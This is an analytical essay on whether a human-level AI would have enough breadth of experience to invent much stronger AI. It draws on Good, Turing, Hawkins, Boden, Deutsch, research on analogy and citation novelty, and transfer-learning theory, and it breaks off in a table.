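# Whether Human-Level AI Would Have Enough Breadth of Experience to Invent Strong AI

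## The argument and its terms

The breadth-of-experience objection is that a machine that had only just reached the human level would not have enough experience of the world to invent much stronger AI. It responds to the many writers who expect that a machine able to do AI research would soon build a better machine, and that the process would repeat until AI had far surpassed human ability. According to the objection, big advances take imagination, and imagination depends on wide experience. A machine without that experience might do a competent researcher's work for years and never come up with the idea needed for the next stage.

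Human-level AI means a system that can do the intellectual work of a capable person, including AI research. Strong AI means AI far beyond human ability. The philosopher John Searle used the phrase differently, for a machine that has a mind. Breadth of experience is the number and variety of domains from which a person or system has learned, whether by reading, observing or acting. The choice to count reading as experience matters a lot because today's AI systems get most of their knowledge from text.

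### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers now usually call this process recursive self-improvement.

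Good's loop begins with a machine that is already far more intelligent than humans. The breadth-of-experience objection concerns the earlier step, from a machine of ordinary human attainments to an ultraintelligent one. Good offered only a guess about that step, which was that if engineers could build the first machine, they could probably build the second for twice the cost.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore and his colleague Ben Goertzel argue that a machine could start an intelligence explosion only if it understood its own design and could think "analytically and imaginatively" about improving it. A machine that could only run a household would not be enough, because human thought would still set the pace of AI research. They date the start of the explosion from the day a qualified machine starts work at an AI laboratory, and they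 follow it to a level 100 or 1,000 times the human one. If the whole factor of 1,000 were speed of thought, they suggest, an AI scientist could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day.

A day at that speed is a little under three years of human thinking. But a mind could reach relativity in that day only if it could also reach it at human speed. Plenty of able physicists had the school physics and three years to think, and did not discover relativity. Someone pressing the objection will say that they lacked the idea, and that running them faster would not have supplied it.

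### Three premises and a conclusion

Put as strongly as possible, the objection runs like this:

1. Getting from human-level AI to strong AI takes creative leaps, meaning new and valuable ideas that routine extension of existing work would not have produced.
2. Such leaps come from experience across many domains.
3. A human-level AI would lack that experience and could not get it quickly.

Therefore a human-level AI would stall before it reached strong AI.

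The conclusion follows only if leaps are necessary for inventing strong AI and breadth of experience is necessary for leaps, as the first two premises must be read. If leaps merely help, or if breadth is only one of several sources of leaps, a lack of breadth would slow the machine without stopping it. The conclusion also depends on the words "could not get it quickly", because a machine that could make up its missing experience in a month would be delayed by only a month.

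The argument supposes a machine that matches people yet lacks something they have, which seems contradictory. The best explanation is that "human-level" means as able as a capable person, and most capable people never make the kind of leap that inventing strong AI would take. A scientific field's leaps come from a few individuals, or from the differences among thousands of researchers who have led different lives. A machine could equal any ordinary member of the field without equalling the whole field, and copies of it would start with the same gaps.

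Loosemore and Goertzel use a higher standard, requiring a machine that can compete with the best that the human intellect can achieve. The best human research includes leaps, so a machine that meets this standard has whatever leaps require, and the objection does not apply to it. The objection then becomes a claim about the time before the intelligence explosion, that such a machine would come much later than one that could hold down a research job. This is a weaker conclusion than a stall, but it would still matter a great deal for forecasting AI.

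### Turing's countryside and Hawkins's training

Alan Turing stated something close to the third premise in 1948, in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He suggested that one sure way to make a thinking machine would be to replace a man part by part with cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. The machine would have to "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself, and even then it would know nothing about food, sex, sport and many other things that interest people. Turing thought the scheme too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to build a brain with little or no body and have it work on subjects such as chess, cryptography and mathematics, which need little contact with the outside world.

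Turing used the gap in experience to decide where to start. He did not infer from it that the machine could have no original ideas. Elsewhere in the report he made a remark about people that weakens the objection as much as it supports it. He wrote that a man on his own develops no intellectual power and has to absorb other people's techniques for about twenty years, after which he may make a few discoveries and pass them on. Experience matters a great deal on this account, but people can pass much of it to one another, and a machine is more likely to be able to acquire that kind than the kind that comes from a walk in the country. Turing was too pessimistic in doubting that a bodiless machine could learn languages, which he thought depended too much on the senses and on moving about.

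Sixty years later Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who founded Palm Computing and then the brain-modelling company Numenta, gave the best-known short version of the case from experience. The magazine IEEE Spectrum had asked him and other technologists about runaway machine intelligence for *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by Zorpette, Horgan and others. Hawkins replied that if "singularity" meant machines designing machines until intelligence shot up in a short time, it would never happen, because intelligence is largely "defined by experience and training" and not only by brain size or algorithms. In the longer quotation in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies on the forum LessWrong, he explains that intelligent machines, like people, would need training in particular domains of expertise, which takes time and deliberate attention.

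Hawkins predicted that machines "will be creative" and that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly, although people sometimes cite the same statement for the view that machines would lack imagination. He denied that there would be runaway growth. His argument is about how fast a machine can gain expertise in each field, and it would apply just as well to a machine with a superb imagination. The usual reply, that many copies could learn at once and share the results, is also about speed. The breadth-of-experience objection is about the source of new ideas, so it could still apply to a machine that trained in an afternoon if that training were narrow.

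### What counts as a leap

The discussion so far has relied on the idea of a creative leap, which is vague. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, did more than most to clarify it. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998), she distinguished three ways of arriving at new ideas: combining familiar ideas, exploring a conceptual space, and transforming such a space. A conceptual space is a structured way of thinking, such as a theory, a style of painting or the rules of a game. There are examples of all three in physics.

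Combination means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. After Ernest Rutherford worked out in 1911 that atoms have a small, heavy nucleus, physicists pictured electrons circling it as planets circle the sun. This was a cross-domain analogy, because they applied a structure of relations from astronomy to a problem about matter. The picture was wrong in important respects, but it was useful to them for about a decade.

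Exploration means working out what a theory contains without changing the theory. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain this. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position on their first night of looking. Such ideas can be unexpected, but once they arrive, as Boden remarks in *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, anyone can see that they follow the rules of the style of thinking that produced them.

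Transformation changes one of the rules. Mercury was also off course, by about 43 arcseconds per century, and Le Verrier tried the same method again, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed. In 1915 Albert Einstein accounted for the discrepancy by dropping Newton's force of gravity and treating gravitation as the curvature of space and time. Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, distinguishes new combinations, which are merely improbable, from ideas that are impossible relative to the space in which a person has been thinking. General relativity was an idea of the second kind, because no search for planets under Newton's laws would have produced it.

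Transformations and the more surprising combinations count as creative leaps. Most exploration does not, although the distinction is hard to apply because whether an idea is a leap can depend on who has it. Good noticed that many chess ideas that take imagination from an amateur are routine for a master.

The premise that leaps come from breadth fits combination best of these kinds of creativity, because nobody can combine ideas they have never encountered. Le Verrier's exploration required mastery of one theory and a great deal of arithmetic. Einstein's case is mixed. He knew where Newtonian physics had problems because he knew physics deeply, but he also needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which came from another field. He learned it with the help of a friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, so part of the breadth came from Grossmann's education.

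In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) argued that AI can model all three forms of creativity, though she did not promise that it would match Shakespeare. In her 1998 paper, she warned that AI would have less trouble generating new ideas than judging them. A machine might produce thousands of candidate leaps and be unable to tell which were good. It would then stall for lack of judgement, which more experience might or might not provide.

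### How a language model learns

Whether a machine lacks experience depends on the kind of machine. Turing imagined a robot, and Hawkins worked on models of the cortex. The most relevant systems now are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers first assemble a pretraining corpus, an enormous body of text (often with images and other data) from sources such as books, websites, scientific papers and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The network receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, and changes all the weights slightly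 to make that token more probable. It repeats this step over trillions of tokens.

The penalty for each forecast is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth gives 3 bits. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the sum of these penalties over the corpus. Good mentioned the same quantity in 1965 as a measure of the information in a statement. The less a person expected the statement to be true, the more information they gain from it.

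Many tokens are trivial to predict, but the next line of a proof is hard to predict without some understanding of the mathematics, and the next move in a chess commentary is hard to predict without some understanding of the position. Reducing the penalty therefore pushes the network to learn regularities in whatever the text is about. The question of generalisation is how far those regularities carry over to cases that differ from the training examples.

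After pretraining, developers usually train the model further. People or other models rate its answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Developers also give it tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass tests, and reward successful attempts. This stage is closer to practice than to reading. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. It gets new information from the text it is given, including the results of any searches or experiments it runs with software tools. When that text is gone, the model retains none of it unless someone saves notes or trains the model again.

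Language model pretraining matches neither Hawkins's nor Turing's account of how a machine would learn. Hawkins expected deliberate training in one domain of expertise after another, but pretraining covers thousands of domains in a single run. Turing's machine would have seen fields and cows but learned little of what people had written about them, whereas a language model learns about them from text without seeing them.

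### Where the argument can break

Any one of the premises could be false while the others hold. First, strong AI might need no imaginative leaps, only more computing power, more data and a long series of small engineering gains. An unimaginative machine could then do the work, and its experience of life would hardly matter. Good's guess about doubling the cost was roughly this view. The relevant evidence is the history of how AI has improved and the record of what machines have so far contributed to AI research.

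The premise that the machine would lack breadth could be false from the start, if a pretraining corpus counts as wide experience, or become false later, if the machine can find new problems and run its own experiments. Someone defending the objection could still make a good argument that a machine may store experience without being able to use it. Good estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, which a machine of the 1960s could already store, and he thought the "near magic" of human memory was in recall rather than retention. A model might know a fact from metallurgy and a problem in medicine and never connect them. Tests of whether models connect what they know would help assess this argument, as would the discoveries that AI systems have already made, if one can trace where the ideas came from.

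The remaining claim is that leaps depend on breadth of experience. It fails if leaps come mainly from deep knowledge of one field, or from making many attempts and sorting them well. Machine-learning researchers can test it by varying the diversity of a model's training data while holding the amount fixed. But it began as a claim about people, so the careers and habits of scientists and inventors are the natural place to check it.

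## How wide experience helps people find new ideas

The premise that creative leaps come from wide experience combines two claims. The first, about the mind, is that people build new ideas out of material they have already met, so a person who has met more has more to build with. Psychologists have tested this claim in laboratories for decades. The second, about careers, is that scientists and inventors with wide experience have better ideas than specialists. The evidence for it was mostly anecdotal until researchers could analyse databases of millions of papers and patents.

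### Imagining from memory

Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can destroy a person's ability to remember events. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) tested whether people with this damage could still imagine events that had never happened. They asked five patients and ten healthy volunteers to imagine ten everyday scenes, including a beach, a museum and a meeting with a friend, and told them to invent something new rather than describe a memory. The patients' descriptions averaged 27.5 on a 60-point scale of richness, compared with 45.1 for the volunteers'. Most of the patients described separate images rather than a single connected place.

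Hassabis and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus provides the spatial setting that holds the details of a scene together. If so, most of the patients had the parts of a scene but could not assemble them. They thought it unlikely that the patients just lacked memories to build with. The healthy volunteers said that their scenes had little in common with anything they remembered. One patient did no better when the researchers gave him pictures, sounds and smells that suited the scene. Another imagined as richly as the volunteers did, despite severe amnesia.

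The psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis put more weight on the memories themselves. In *The cognitive neuroscience of constructive memory* (2007), they start from the view that people remember an event by piecing it together, and sometimes get it wrong. They hold that people imagine a new event by recombining pieces of old ones, an idea they call constructive episodic simulation. The same flexibility that lets people plan for a situation they have never been in also leads them to confuse what they imagined with what happened.

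Brain scans fit this account fairly well. *The Future of Memory* (Schacter, Addis and colleagues, 2012) reports that much the same network of brain regions becomes active when people remember the past and imagine the future. Some studies found more activity in the hippocampus for imagined events than for remembered ones, which Schacter and Addis attribute to the extra work of recombining details.

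But personal memories are only part of what people use to imagine the future. People with semantic dementia gradually lose their general knowledge, such as what a museum is for, while keeping many memories of their own lives. Schacter and colleagues report that these patients could describe past events in normal detail but had trouble imagining future ones. The team that tested them suggested that general knowledge provides a scaffolding for the details.

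Some people with poor memories of their own lives can still imagine well. In *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) studied Jon, who had had amnesia since childhood and had lost half the volume of his hippocampi, but could imagine rich scenes. Schacter and colleagues think people like Jon may rely on detailed general knowledge, or on the few personal memories they retain. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) asked amnesic patients to work out how a complicated series of events might have gone differently, and the patients did about as well as healthy people.

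Jon's case suggests that imagination may not depend entirely on remembered episodes. This matters for the objection because people can get general knowledge from books, so a machine that had only read about the world might still have what it needs to imagine things.

None of these experiments asked anyone for a good new idea, and imagining a beach is very different from inventing a theory. Kevin Madore, Addis and Schacter tried to study something closer to invention. *Evaluating the effects of episodic and semantic memory induction procedures* describes an exercise they designed, in which people watch an event and then practise recalling its details. They hold that people who have just done the exercise produce more new ideas, because they are readier to retrieve and recombine details from their own past. If they are right, remembering contributes to having ideas, but the exercise changes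 how people search their past experience without adding to it.

### How analogy works

Recombining details can produce a new scene, but the leaps the objection is about usually carry something more abstract from one subject to another. The psychologist Dedre Gentner explained how this works in *Structure-Mapping* (1983), which is still the standard theory of analogy. Her main example was the comparison between the atom and the solar system.

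Gentner distinguishes the attributes of an object from the relations between objects. The sun's attributes include being yellow, hot and massive. Its relations to the planets include attracting them, being more massive than they are, and having them revolve around it. In an analogy between the solar system and the atom, a person pairs the sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron, ignores attributes such as the sun's color, and tries to apply the relations to the atom.

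People don't carry over every relation, either. The sun is hotter than the planets, but this has no place in the analogy. Gentner's explanation is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, particularly a system held together by causes. In the solar system the connected part is roughly:

CAUSE [ATTRACTS (sun, planet) and MORE MASSIVE (sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun)]

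Temperature plays no part in that system, so people leave it out of the analogy. She called this preference systematicity. Once people have matched the two systems, they can use one to fill gaps in the other. For example, if attraction by a heavy centre explains the orbits of planets, perhaps attraction by the nucleus explains the behaviour of electrons.

An idea borrowed from another field is a guess, and it can be wrong. For example, if electrons orbited the nucleus as planets orbit the sun, then according to the physics of 1911 they would radiate away their energy and fall into the nucleus almost at once. Niels Bohr had to add new rules to the model to keep the atom from collapsing.

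Two things have a surface similarity when their attributes are alike, and a structural similarity when their systems of relations are alike. Surface similarity has much more influence over what comes to mind, which makes it harder to benefit from wide experience. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people read about a hawk who stops a hunter's attacks by giving him some of her feathers. The story later came to mind more readily when they read about an eagle and a sportsman than when they read about a small country that ends a neighbour's missile attacks by offering to sell it computers. Yet when people saw the stories side by side, they judged the one about the country to be the better match.

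### The general and the tumour

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak measured the size of this problem in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) and follow-up experiments. They used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through, and a weak ray would harm neither. How can a doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour without destroying the healthy tissue?

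The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Each ray is too weak to harm the tissue it passes through, but together they are strong enough to destroy the tumour. Only about 10 percent of the students found this solution without help.

Gick and Holyoak had some students read a story before giving them the puzzle. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but the defenders have mined them all. Small groups can pass safely, but a large force would set off the mines. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at the same time. The story contains the solution to the tumour problem. The army corresponds to the radiation, the fortress to the tumour, and the mined roads to the healthy tissue.

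About 30 percent of students who had read the story solved the puzzle unprompted. When the experimenters told students that the story might help, about 75 percent solved it. The figures varied between experiments, but the gap was consistently large.

The hint contained no information about rays or tumours, so it could only have helped students use what they had just read. Nearly half of them had the right analogy in memory and could apply it when told to look, but didn't think of it on their own, even though they had read the story minutes earlier. A scientist would presumably be even less likely to think of something from a lecture in another subject twenty years before.

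Broad experience therefore helps only if something connects it to the problem. In later experiments, Gick and Holyoak found that students were better at making this connection if they had read and compared two stories with the same structure. Comparing a military story with one about firefighting, for example, made it easier to notice the idea of converging weak forces, which isn't specific to either subject. So varied experience gives people more possible analogies, and it can also teach them to recognise a structure in a new setting.

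Deep knowledge of one subject helps too. Liu and colleagues describe a study that asked people to complete a comparison beginning "a floating balloon is like". Novices mostly chose other things in the air, such as a kite or a leaf. Expert geoscientists could see past the balloon's appearance to the physics, and chose cases with the same mechanism, such as warm water rising through a cold sea. Someone who knew a little about a hundred subjects might know more analogies than a geoscientist but be worse at finding the right one.

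### Papers and patents

Laboratory experiments can show how an analogy works, but not whether people with wide experience make more discoveries. Researchers have studied that question using publication records, where they can detect an unusual mix of sources.

Brian Uzzi, Satyam Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analysed 17.9 million papers. They took every pair of journals in a paper's reference list and compared how often scientists cite those two journals together with how often the pair would occur by chance. They estimated chance by shuffling the citations between papers. The comparison gives each pair a score:

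z = (observed frequency − expected frequency) / standard deviation

A high z means the combination is conventional, and a negative z means scientists make it less often than expected by chance. A paper with thirty references has hundreds of pairs, so Uzzi and colleagues summarised each paper with two numbers. The median z measures how conventional the paper is overall, and the tenth-percentile z measures how unusual its most unusual combinations are.

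A paper counted as a hit if it was among the top 5 percent by citations. Papers that were highly conventional overall but also contained some very unusual combinations became hits about 9 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 6 percent for papers with only one of these properties and about 2 percent for papers with neither. The most successful papers drew mainly on an established body of knowledge and added a little from an unexpected source. Papers made up entirely of unusual combinations did no better than conventional ones.

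In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (2023), Feng Shi and James Evans built a statistical model to predict which combinations of topics and fields would appear in the next year's publications, then looked at those the model rated least likely. They measured novelty by surprisal, which is also the penalty used in training a language model. Their data covered about 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million American patents.

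A paper's keywords can be used to measure how novel its contents are, and the journals it cites to measure how novel its context is. BLAST, a program for searching databases of proteins and DNA, shows why it is useful to separate the two. The paper that introduced it was in the 97th percentile for novelty of context, because it drew on both computing and biology, but only in the 15th for novelty of contents. Although it reported no surprising biological finding, it is one of the most cited papers ever.

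A hit in this study was a paper in the top 10 percent by citations for its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising contents were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits. Papers with the most surprising contexts were about four times as likely, and papers with both were about five times as likely, which means nearly half of those with both were hits. The most surprising patented inventions were only about twice as likely as a random one to be hits, and the mix of fields was a weaker predictor than it was for papers. Shi and Evans suggest that this is because disciplinary boundaries matter less to inventors and patent examiners than to scientists and their reviewers.

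These are large effects, but citations are an imperfect measure of creative leaps. A paper that joins two fields has two sets of readers who might cite it, even if the idea is no better. BLAST earned its citations by being useful to many biologists. When Shi and Evans looked at awards instead, they found that papers that won Nobel Prizes had unusually novel contents but drew on a less surprising mix of fields than the average paper. They attribute this to disciplines giving out the awards and undervaluing work that crosses their boundaries. Another possible explanation is that many of the most important discoveries come from within a field. *The boundary-spanning mechanisms of Nobel Prize winning papers* also criticizes citation studies, arguing that a correlation between unusual combinations and high citation counts offers no specific insight into prize-winning work.

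### Careers and early training

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (2025), a review in the journal Science by Arne Güllich, Michael Barth and colleagues, brought together evidence on nearly 35,000 top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, leading chess players and famous composers. The best young performers and the best adult performers were mostly different people. Those who reached the highest level as adults tended to have progressed more slowly in their early years and to have practised several disciplines, while the best young performers had concentrated on one.

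The most detailed measurements come from sport. *Predictors of Junior Versus Senior Elite Performance are Opposite* combines 71 study reports covering 9,241 athletes and finds that the factors associated with success among juniors are associated with less success among adults. According to *Participation patterns in talent development in youth sports*, world-class adult athletes generally started their main sport later than national-level athletes, did less coached practice in it when young, and spent more years on other sports. They still practiced their main sport a great deal.

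This pattern could arise even if athletes don't carry ideas from one sport to another. Children who try several sports are more likely to find one that suits them, and they may avoid injuries or boredom. The pattern could also come from comparing only exceptional people. Suppose that talent and early specialisation both help someone reach the national team. Then an athlete who got there without specialising early is likely to have had more talent, and so is more likely to go on to win medals. Among team members, late specialisers would do better, even if early specialisation helped everyone. Comparing Nobel laureates with other distinguished scientists has the same problem.

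For these reasons, the research on top performers is weak evidence about where ideas come from, but it does count against the view that narrow training from an early age is the only way to become a top performer.

### Near and distant sources

If breadth helps because it supplies distant analogies, ideas with distant sources should be better than ideas with near ones. Joel Chan, Steven Dow and Christian Schunn (2015) tested this in *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources of inspiration?* using OpenIDEO, a website where people propose solutions to social problems and cite the earlier ideas that inspired them. From the text of hundreds of proposals across twelve design challenges, they estimated how far each proposal's sources were from the problem in subject matter. They measured creativity by whether the proposal made the challenge's shortlist. Proposals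 that cited sources were more likely to be shortlisted than proposals that cited none, but those with nearer sources were more likely to be shortlisted than those with distant ones.

Participants on OpenIDEO chose their own sources, so people with weaker ideas may have been more likely to look further afield. An experiment can avoid this problem by choosing the sources at random. In a study comparing people with language models, Liu and colleagues asked 140 people to invent new features for everyday products. Half the ideas came from people who had to borrow a property from an unrelated source, so someone designing a backpack might have to start from a cactus. The rest came from people who thought of an unmet need and tried to meet it. Other people rated the borrowed ideas 2.93 out of 5 for originality on average, against 2.57 for the others. More distant sources also produced more original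 ideas.

The ideas became more original but less useful. One person, asked to base a desk design on a pickle, proposed a green desk that smelled of vinegar and released juice when squeezed. Raters gave it 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness. Participants mostly borrowed a source's appearance rather than its structure. The few who transferred a mechanism or an organising principle produced more useful ideas, but only slightly more original ones.

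This probably explains why the two studies seem to disagree. The OpenIDEO shortlist favored ideas that would work, while Liu and colleagues' originality scale gave higher scores to unexpected ideas. A creative leap has to meet both standards. Distant sources make it easier to find new ideas, but the person using them has to know the problem well enough to pick out the valuable ones. The instructions may also explain some of the difference in the experiment, since telling people to think about users' needs presumably steers them towards practical ideas.

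Scientists also often draw analogies from within their own field. Liu and colleagues mention that the psychologists Kevin Dunbar and Isabelle Blanchette observed scientists generating hypotheses by carrying relations from one biological system to another. These analogies transfer real structure, but they require breadth within biology rather than across all human knowledge.

### The cost of changing field

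Scientists who move into a new subject bring outside knowledge to it, but their new work tends to have less impact the further they move. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues (2025) found this in *The pivot penalty in research*, a study of millions of papers and patents. We would expect the opposite if wide experience mattered most. They measured a researcher's move by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those the same person had cited in the previous few years. Among papers from 2020, about 7 percent of those closest to the researchers' previous work reached the top 5 percent by citations, compared with about 2 percent of those furthest from it.

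People may change field because their work is already going badly, in which case the change may not be what harms their work. To check this, Hill and colleagues looked at scientists who had an outside reason to move. Some had built on other people's papers that journals later retracted, and many took up research on COVID-19 when the pandemic began. Among these scientists too, those who moved further did worse. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of unusual combinations provide, although these events affected particular groups of scientists who had little time to prepare.

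The penalty could also arise partly from how others receive a newcomer's work. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a penalty in PhD admissions, where an average-sized change of field was associated with a drop of 0.8 percentage points in the chance of admission, from a base of 15 percent. A letter from someone in the new field seemed to remove most of the penalty, but the estimate was too uncertain to be sure. Admissions committees may have been right that these applicants were less well prepared, or they may have trusted a familiar name. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of the working paper by Hill and colleagues, the reviewer thought that the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the effect, and that Hill and colleagues had not looked hard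 enough for the benefits of moving.

Staying with a familiar topic is sometimes riskier than moving to a new one. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The turning point was AlexNet, a network that beat its rivals at recognising images in 2012. Researchers who kept to their old topics afterwards still published more papers than those who moved, but their papers had less impact. Those who moved furthest from their earlier work had the most impact, and those with the most past success adapted more slowly. This evidence comes from the field that would have to invent strong AI, where an entire approach lost much of its value within a few years.

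Someone who has just changed field, though, doesn't yet have wide experience, because they know the old subject well and the new one badly. After ten years they might know both well, and Bao and colleagues cite research in which frequent changes of topic lowered productivity early in a career and raised it later. The penalty is best understood as a loss incurred while acquiring breadth. It is large for people because learning a new field takes years. It might be much smaller for a machine that learned faster, so the speed of learning that Hawkins emphasised matters to this form of the objection too.

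### One head or many

The studies of papers cannot by themselves show whose experience was wide, because a paper with an unusual mix of references might have one author with two degrees or two authors with one degree each. Shi and Evans tried to separate these cases by measuring how unusual a mix of fields each author had published in, how unusual a mix the team had between them, and how far the team's usual fields were from the journal where the paper appeared. They called this last distance the novelty of the "expedition". For example, physicists make an expedition when they publish a solution to a biological problem in a biology journal.

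The chance of a hit rose gradually with the variety of an author's career and of the team, and much faster with the length of the expedition. Papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. This held even for teams whose members had ordinary careers in similar fields. Such people have deep experience of one subject rather than wide experience in the usual sense, and they have found a problem in another subject that their knowledge can solve.

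This may not contradict the pivot penalty. Researchers in both studies end up far from their own fields, but the studies measure that distance differently. Hill and colleagues looked at what a researcher cites. Physicists who solve a biological problem with familiar physics may still cite mostly physics, so by that measure they have hardly moved, even though they are publishing for biologists. Outsiders may do best when they use their own expertise, and badly when they set it aside and compete with specialists on the specialists' terms. Shi and Evans also saw only the expeditions that ended in a publication. Hill and colleagues found that large moves are less likely to be published, so many other expeditions may have failed.

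Breadth can also be spread across a team. Uzzi and colleagues found that teams were 38 percent more likely than single authors to add unusual combinations to otherwise conventional work. Einstein could rely on Grossmann for the geometry, but he had to know that geometry might solve his problem and that Grossmann was the person to ask.

If breadth can be spread across a group, then having access to wide experience matters more for an inventor than having that experience personally. A machine could get that access from human colleagues, a library, or other machines with different training. Copies of itself would add little, because a team produces unusual combinations by drawing on its members' differences.

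### Deutsch on conjecture

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, rejects the assumption behind all of this research that ideas come in some way from experience. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in arguing that people arrive at explanations by guessing, never by deriving them from experience, and then use experience to find out which guesses are wrong.

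One of Deutsch's arguments is that science explains what nobody has experienced. The stars look like small cold lights, and looking at them longer doesn't suggest a nuclear reaction at millions of degrees. Any set of observations is also compatible with indefinitely many theories, so the observations can't determine which one is right. Before they had science, people watched the night sky for thousands of generations and learned very little about what stars are. He believes this changed because a tradition of criticism grew, in which people looked for explanations that are hard to vary.

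His example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter grieves each year while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. A storyteller could replace the goddess, or her reason for being sad, and the story would explain winter just as well. The explanation that the Earth's axis is tilted allows no such changes. It implies that the southern hemisphere has winter while the northern has summer, and it would fail if that turned out to be false.

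If Deutsch is right, breadth of experience cannot be the source of creative leaps, because no amount of observation produces an explanation without somebody guessing. He writes that people create these guesses by "rearranging, combining, altering and adding to existing ideas", so the stock of existing ideas still matters. This process is close to what Boden meant by combination and transformation.

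A critic can reply that guessing is too unguided to account for discovery, because there are so many possible theories that scientists who guess well must be drawing on something. Gick and Holyoak's results partly support this reply, since reading the story about the general made students several times more likely to guess the right answer. Deutsch could accept this result, because the story gave the students an idea, not an observation of rays or tumours, and they still had to conjecture that it applied. The remaining disagreement is about how much discovery depends on the supply of ideas and how much on the ability to alter and criticise them, and the experiments on analogy don't settle it.

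The remaining premise is much too weak to support the objection. An inventor needs ideas to work on, a problem those ideas do not solve, and a way to test the results. Ideas from distant subjects make success more likely, but people can pass ideas on in writing, and a test can be as narrow as whether a theory explains a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Unusual combinations of ideas are also not necessary for success, at least as measured by citations. In Uzzi and colleagues' data, highly conventional papers without such combinations became hits slightly more often than the average paper.

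In *Creative Blocks* (2012), an essay on artificial general intelligence, Deutsch argued that the field lacked a theory of how minds create explanations, and that no amount of improvement to existing kinds of programs would make up for this. On his account, wider experience would not help a machine that could not form conjectures, while a machine that could form them would already have the ability that human inventors have and could work to fill gaps in its experience.

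## How varied training data help a model generalise and discover

Researchers can train copies of a neural network on equal amounts of data that differ in variety, then test them on unfamiliar problems. This is roughly like giving the same scientist both a broad and a narrow education and comparing the discoveries that follow, which nobody can do. It avoids a weakness in the research on careers, where people choose for themselves what to study and when to change field.

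### Learning what tasks have in common

Variety helps a learner when different tasks share structure. Engineers who want a network to spot a disease in medical scans often start with one that has already learned to classify ordinary photographs, and retrain only its last few layers. The earlier layers detect edges, textures and shapes, which are useful in nearly any picture, so the network needs far fewer scans than one trained from scratch.

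Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, proved a limit on how badly such a learner can do. They treat every task as having two steps. A function h turns the raw input into features that all the tasks share, and a simpler function f, different for each task, turns those features into an answer. The learner gets n examples of each of t training tasks and uses them to estimate h. It then gets m examples of a new task, for which it has to learn only f. Its extra error on the new task, compared with the best possible predictor of this form, is at most about

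(1/ν) × √[(C(H) + t × C(F)) / (n × t)] + √[C(F) / m]

C(H) is the complexity of the shared features, roughly the number of quantities the learner has to estimate to learn them, and C(F) is the complexity of the rule for a single task. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so its values are useful only for comparison.

The remaining symbol, ν (nu), measures the diversity of the training tasks. Suppose the learner has one of the features wrong. If many training tasks depend on that feature, the mistake causes errors in training and the learner can correct it. If none of them does, the mistake causes no errors until a new task needs the feature. Tripuraneni and colleagues call the training tasks diverse if the most harm a mistake about the features can do on a new task is no more than 1/ν times the average harm it does on the training tasks, plus a small allowance. When ν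 is close to 1, training exposes almost every serious mistake, and the closer ν is to 0, the more serious the mistakes that training can miss.

Suppose that C(H) is 10,000 and C(F) is 10, that the learner gets 1,000 examples of the new task, and that ν is 0.5. With 10 training tasks of 10,000 examples each, the part of the formula for the shared features is 0.64. Learning the new task's own rule adds 0.10, for a total of 0.74. With 1,000 training tasks of the same size, the total falls to 0.19. A learner that ignored the training tasks would have to estimate everything from its 1,000 new examples, and its limit would be about 3.2. It would need about 280,000 examples of the new task to lower that limit to 0.19.

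| Training tasks | Examples per task | ν | Limit on extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
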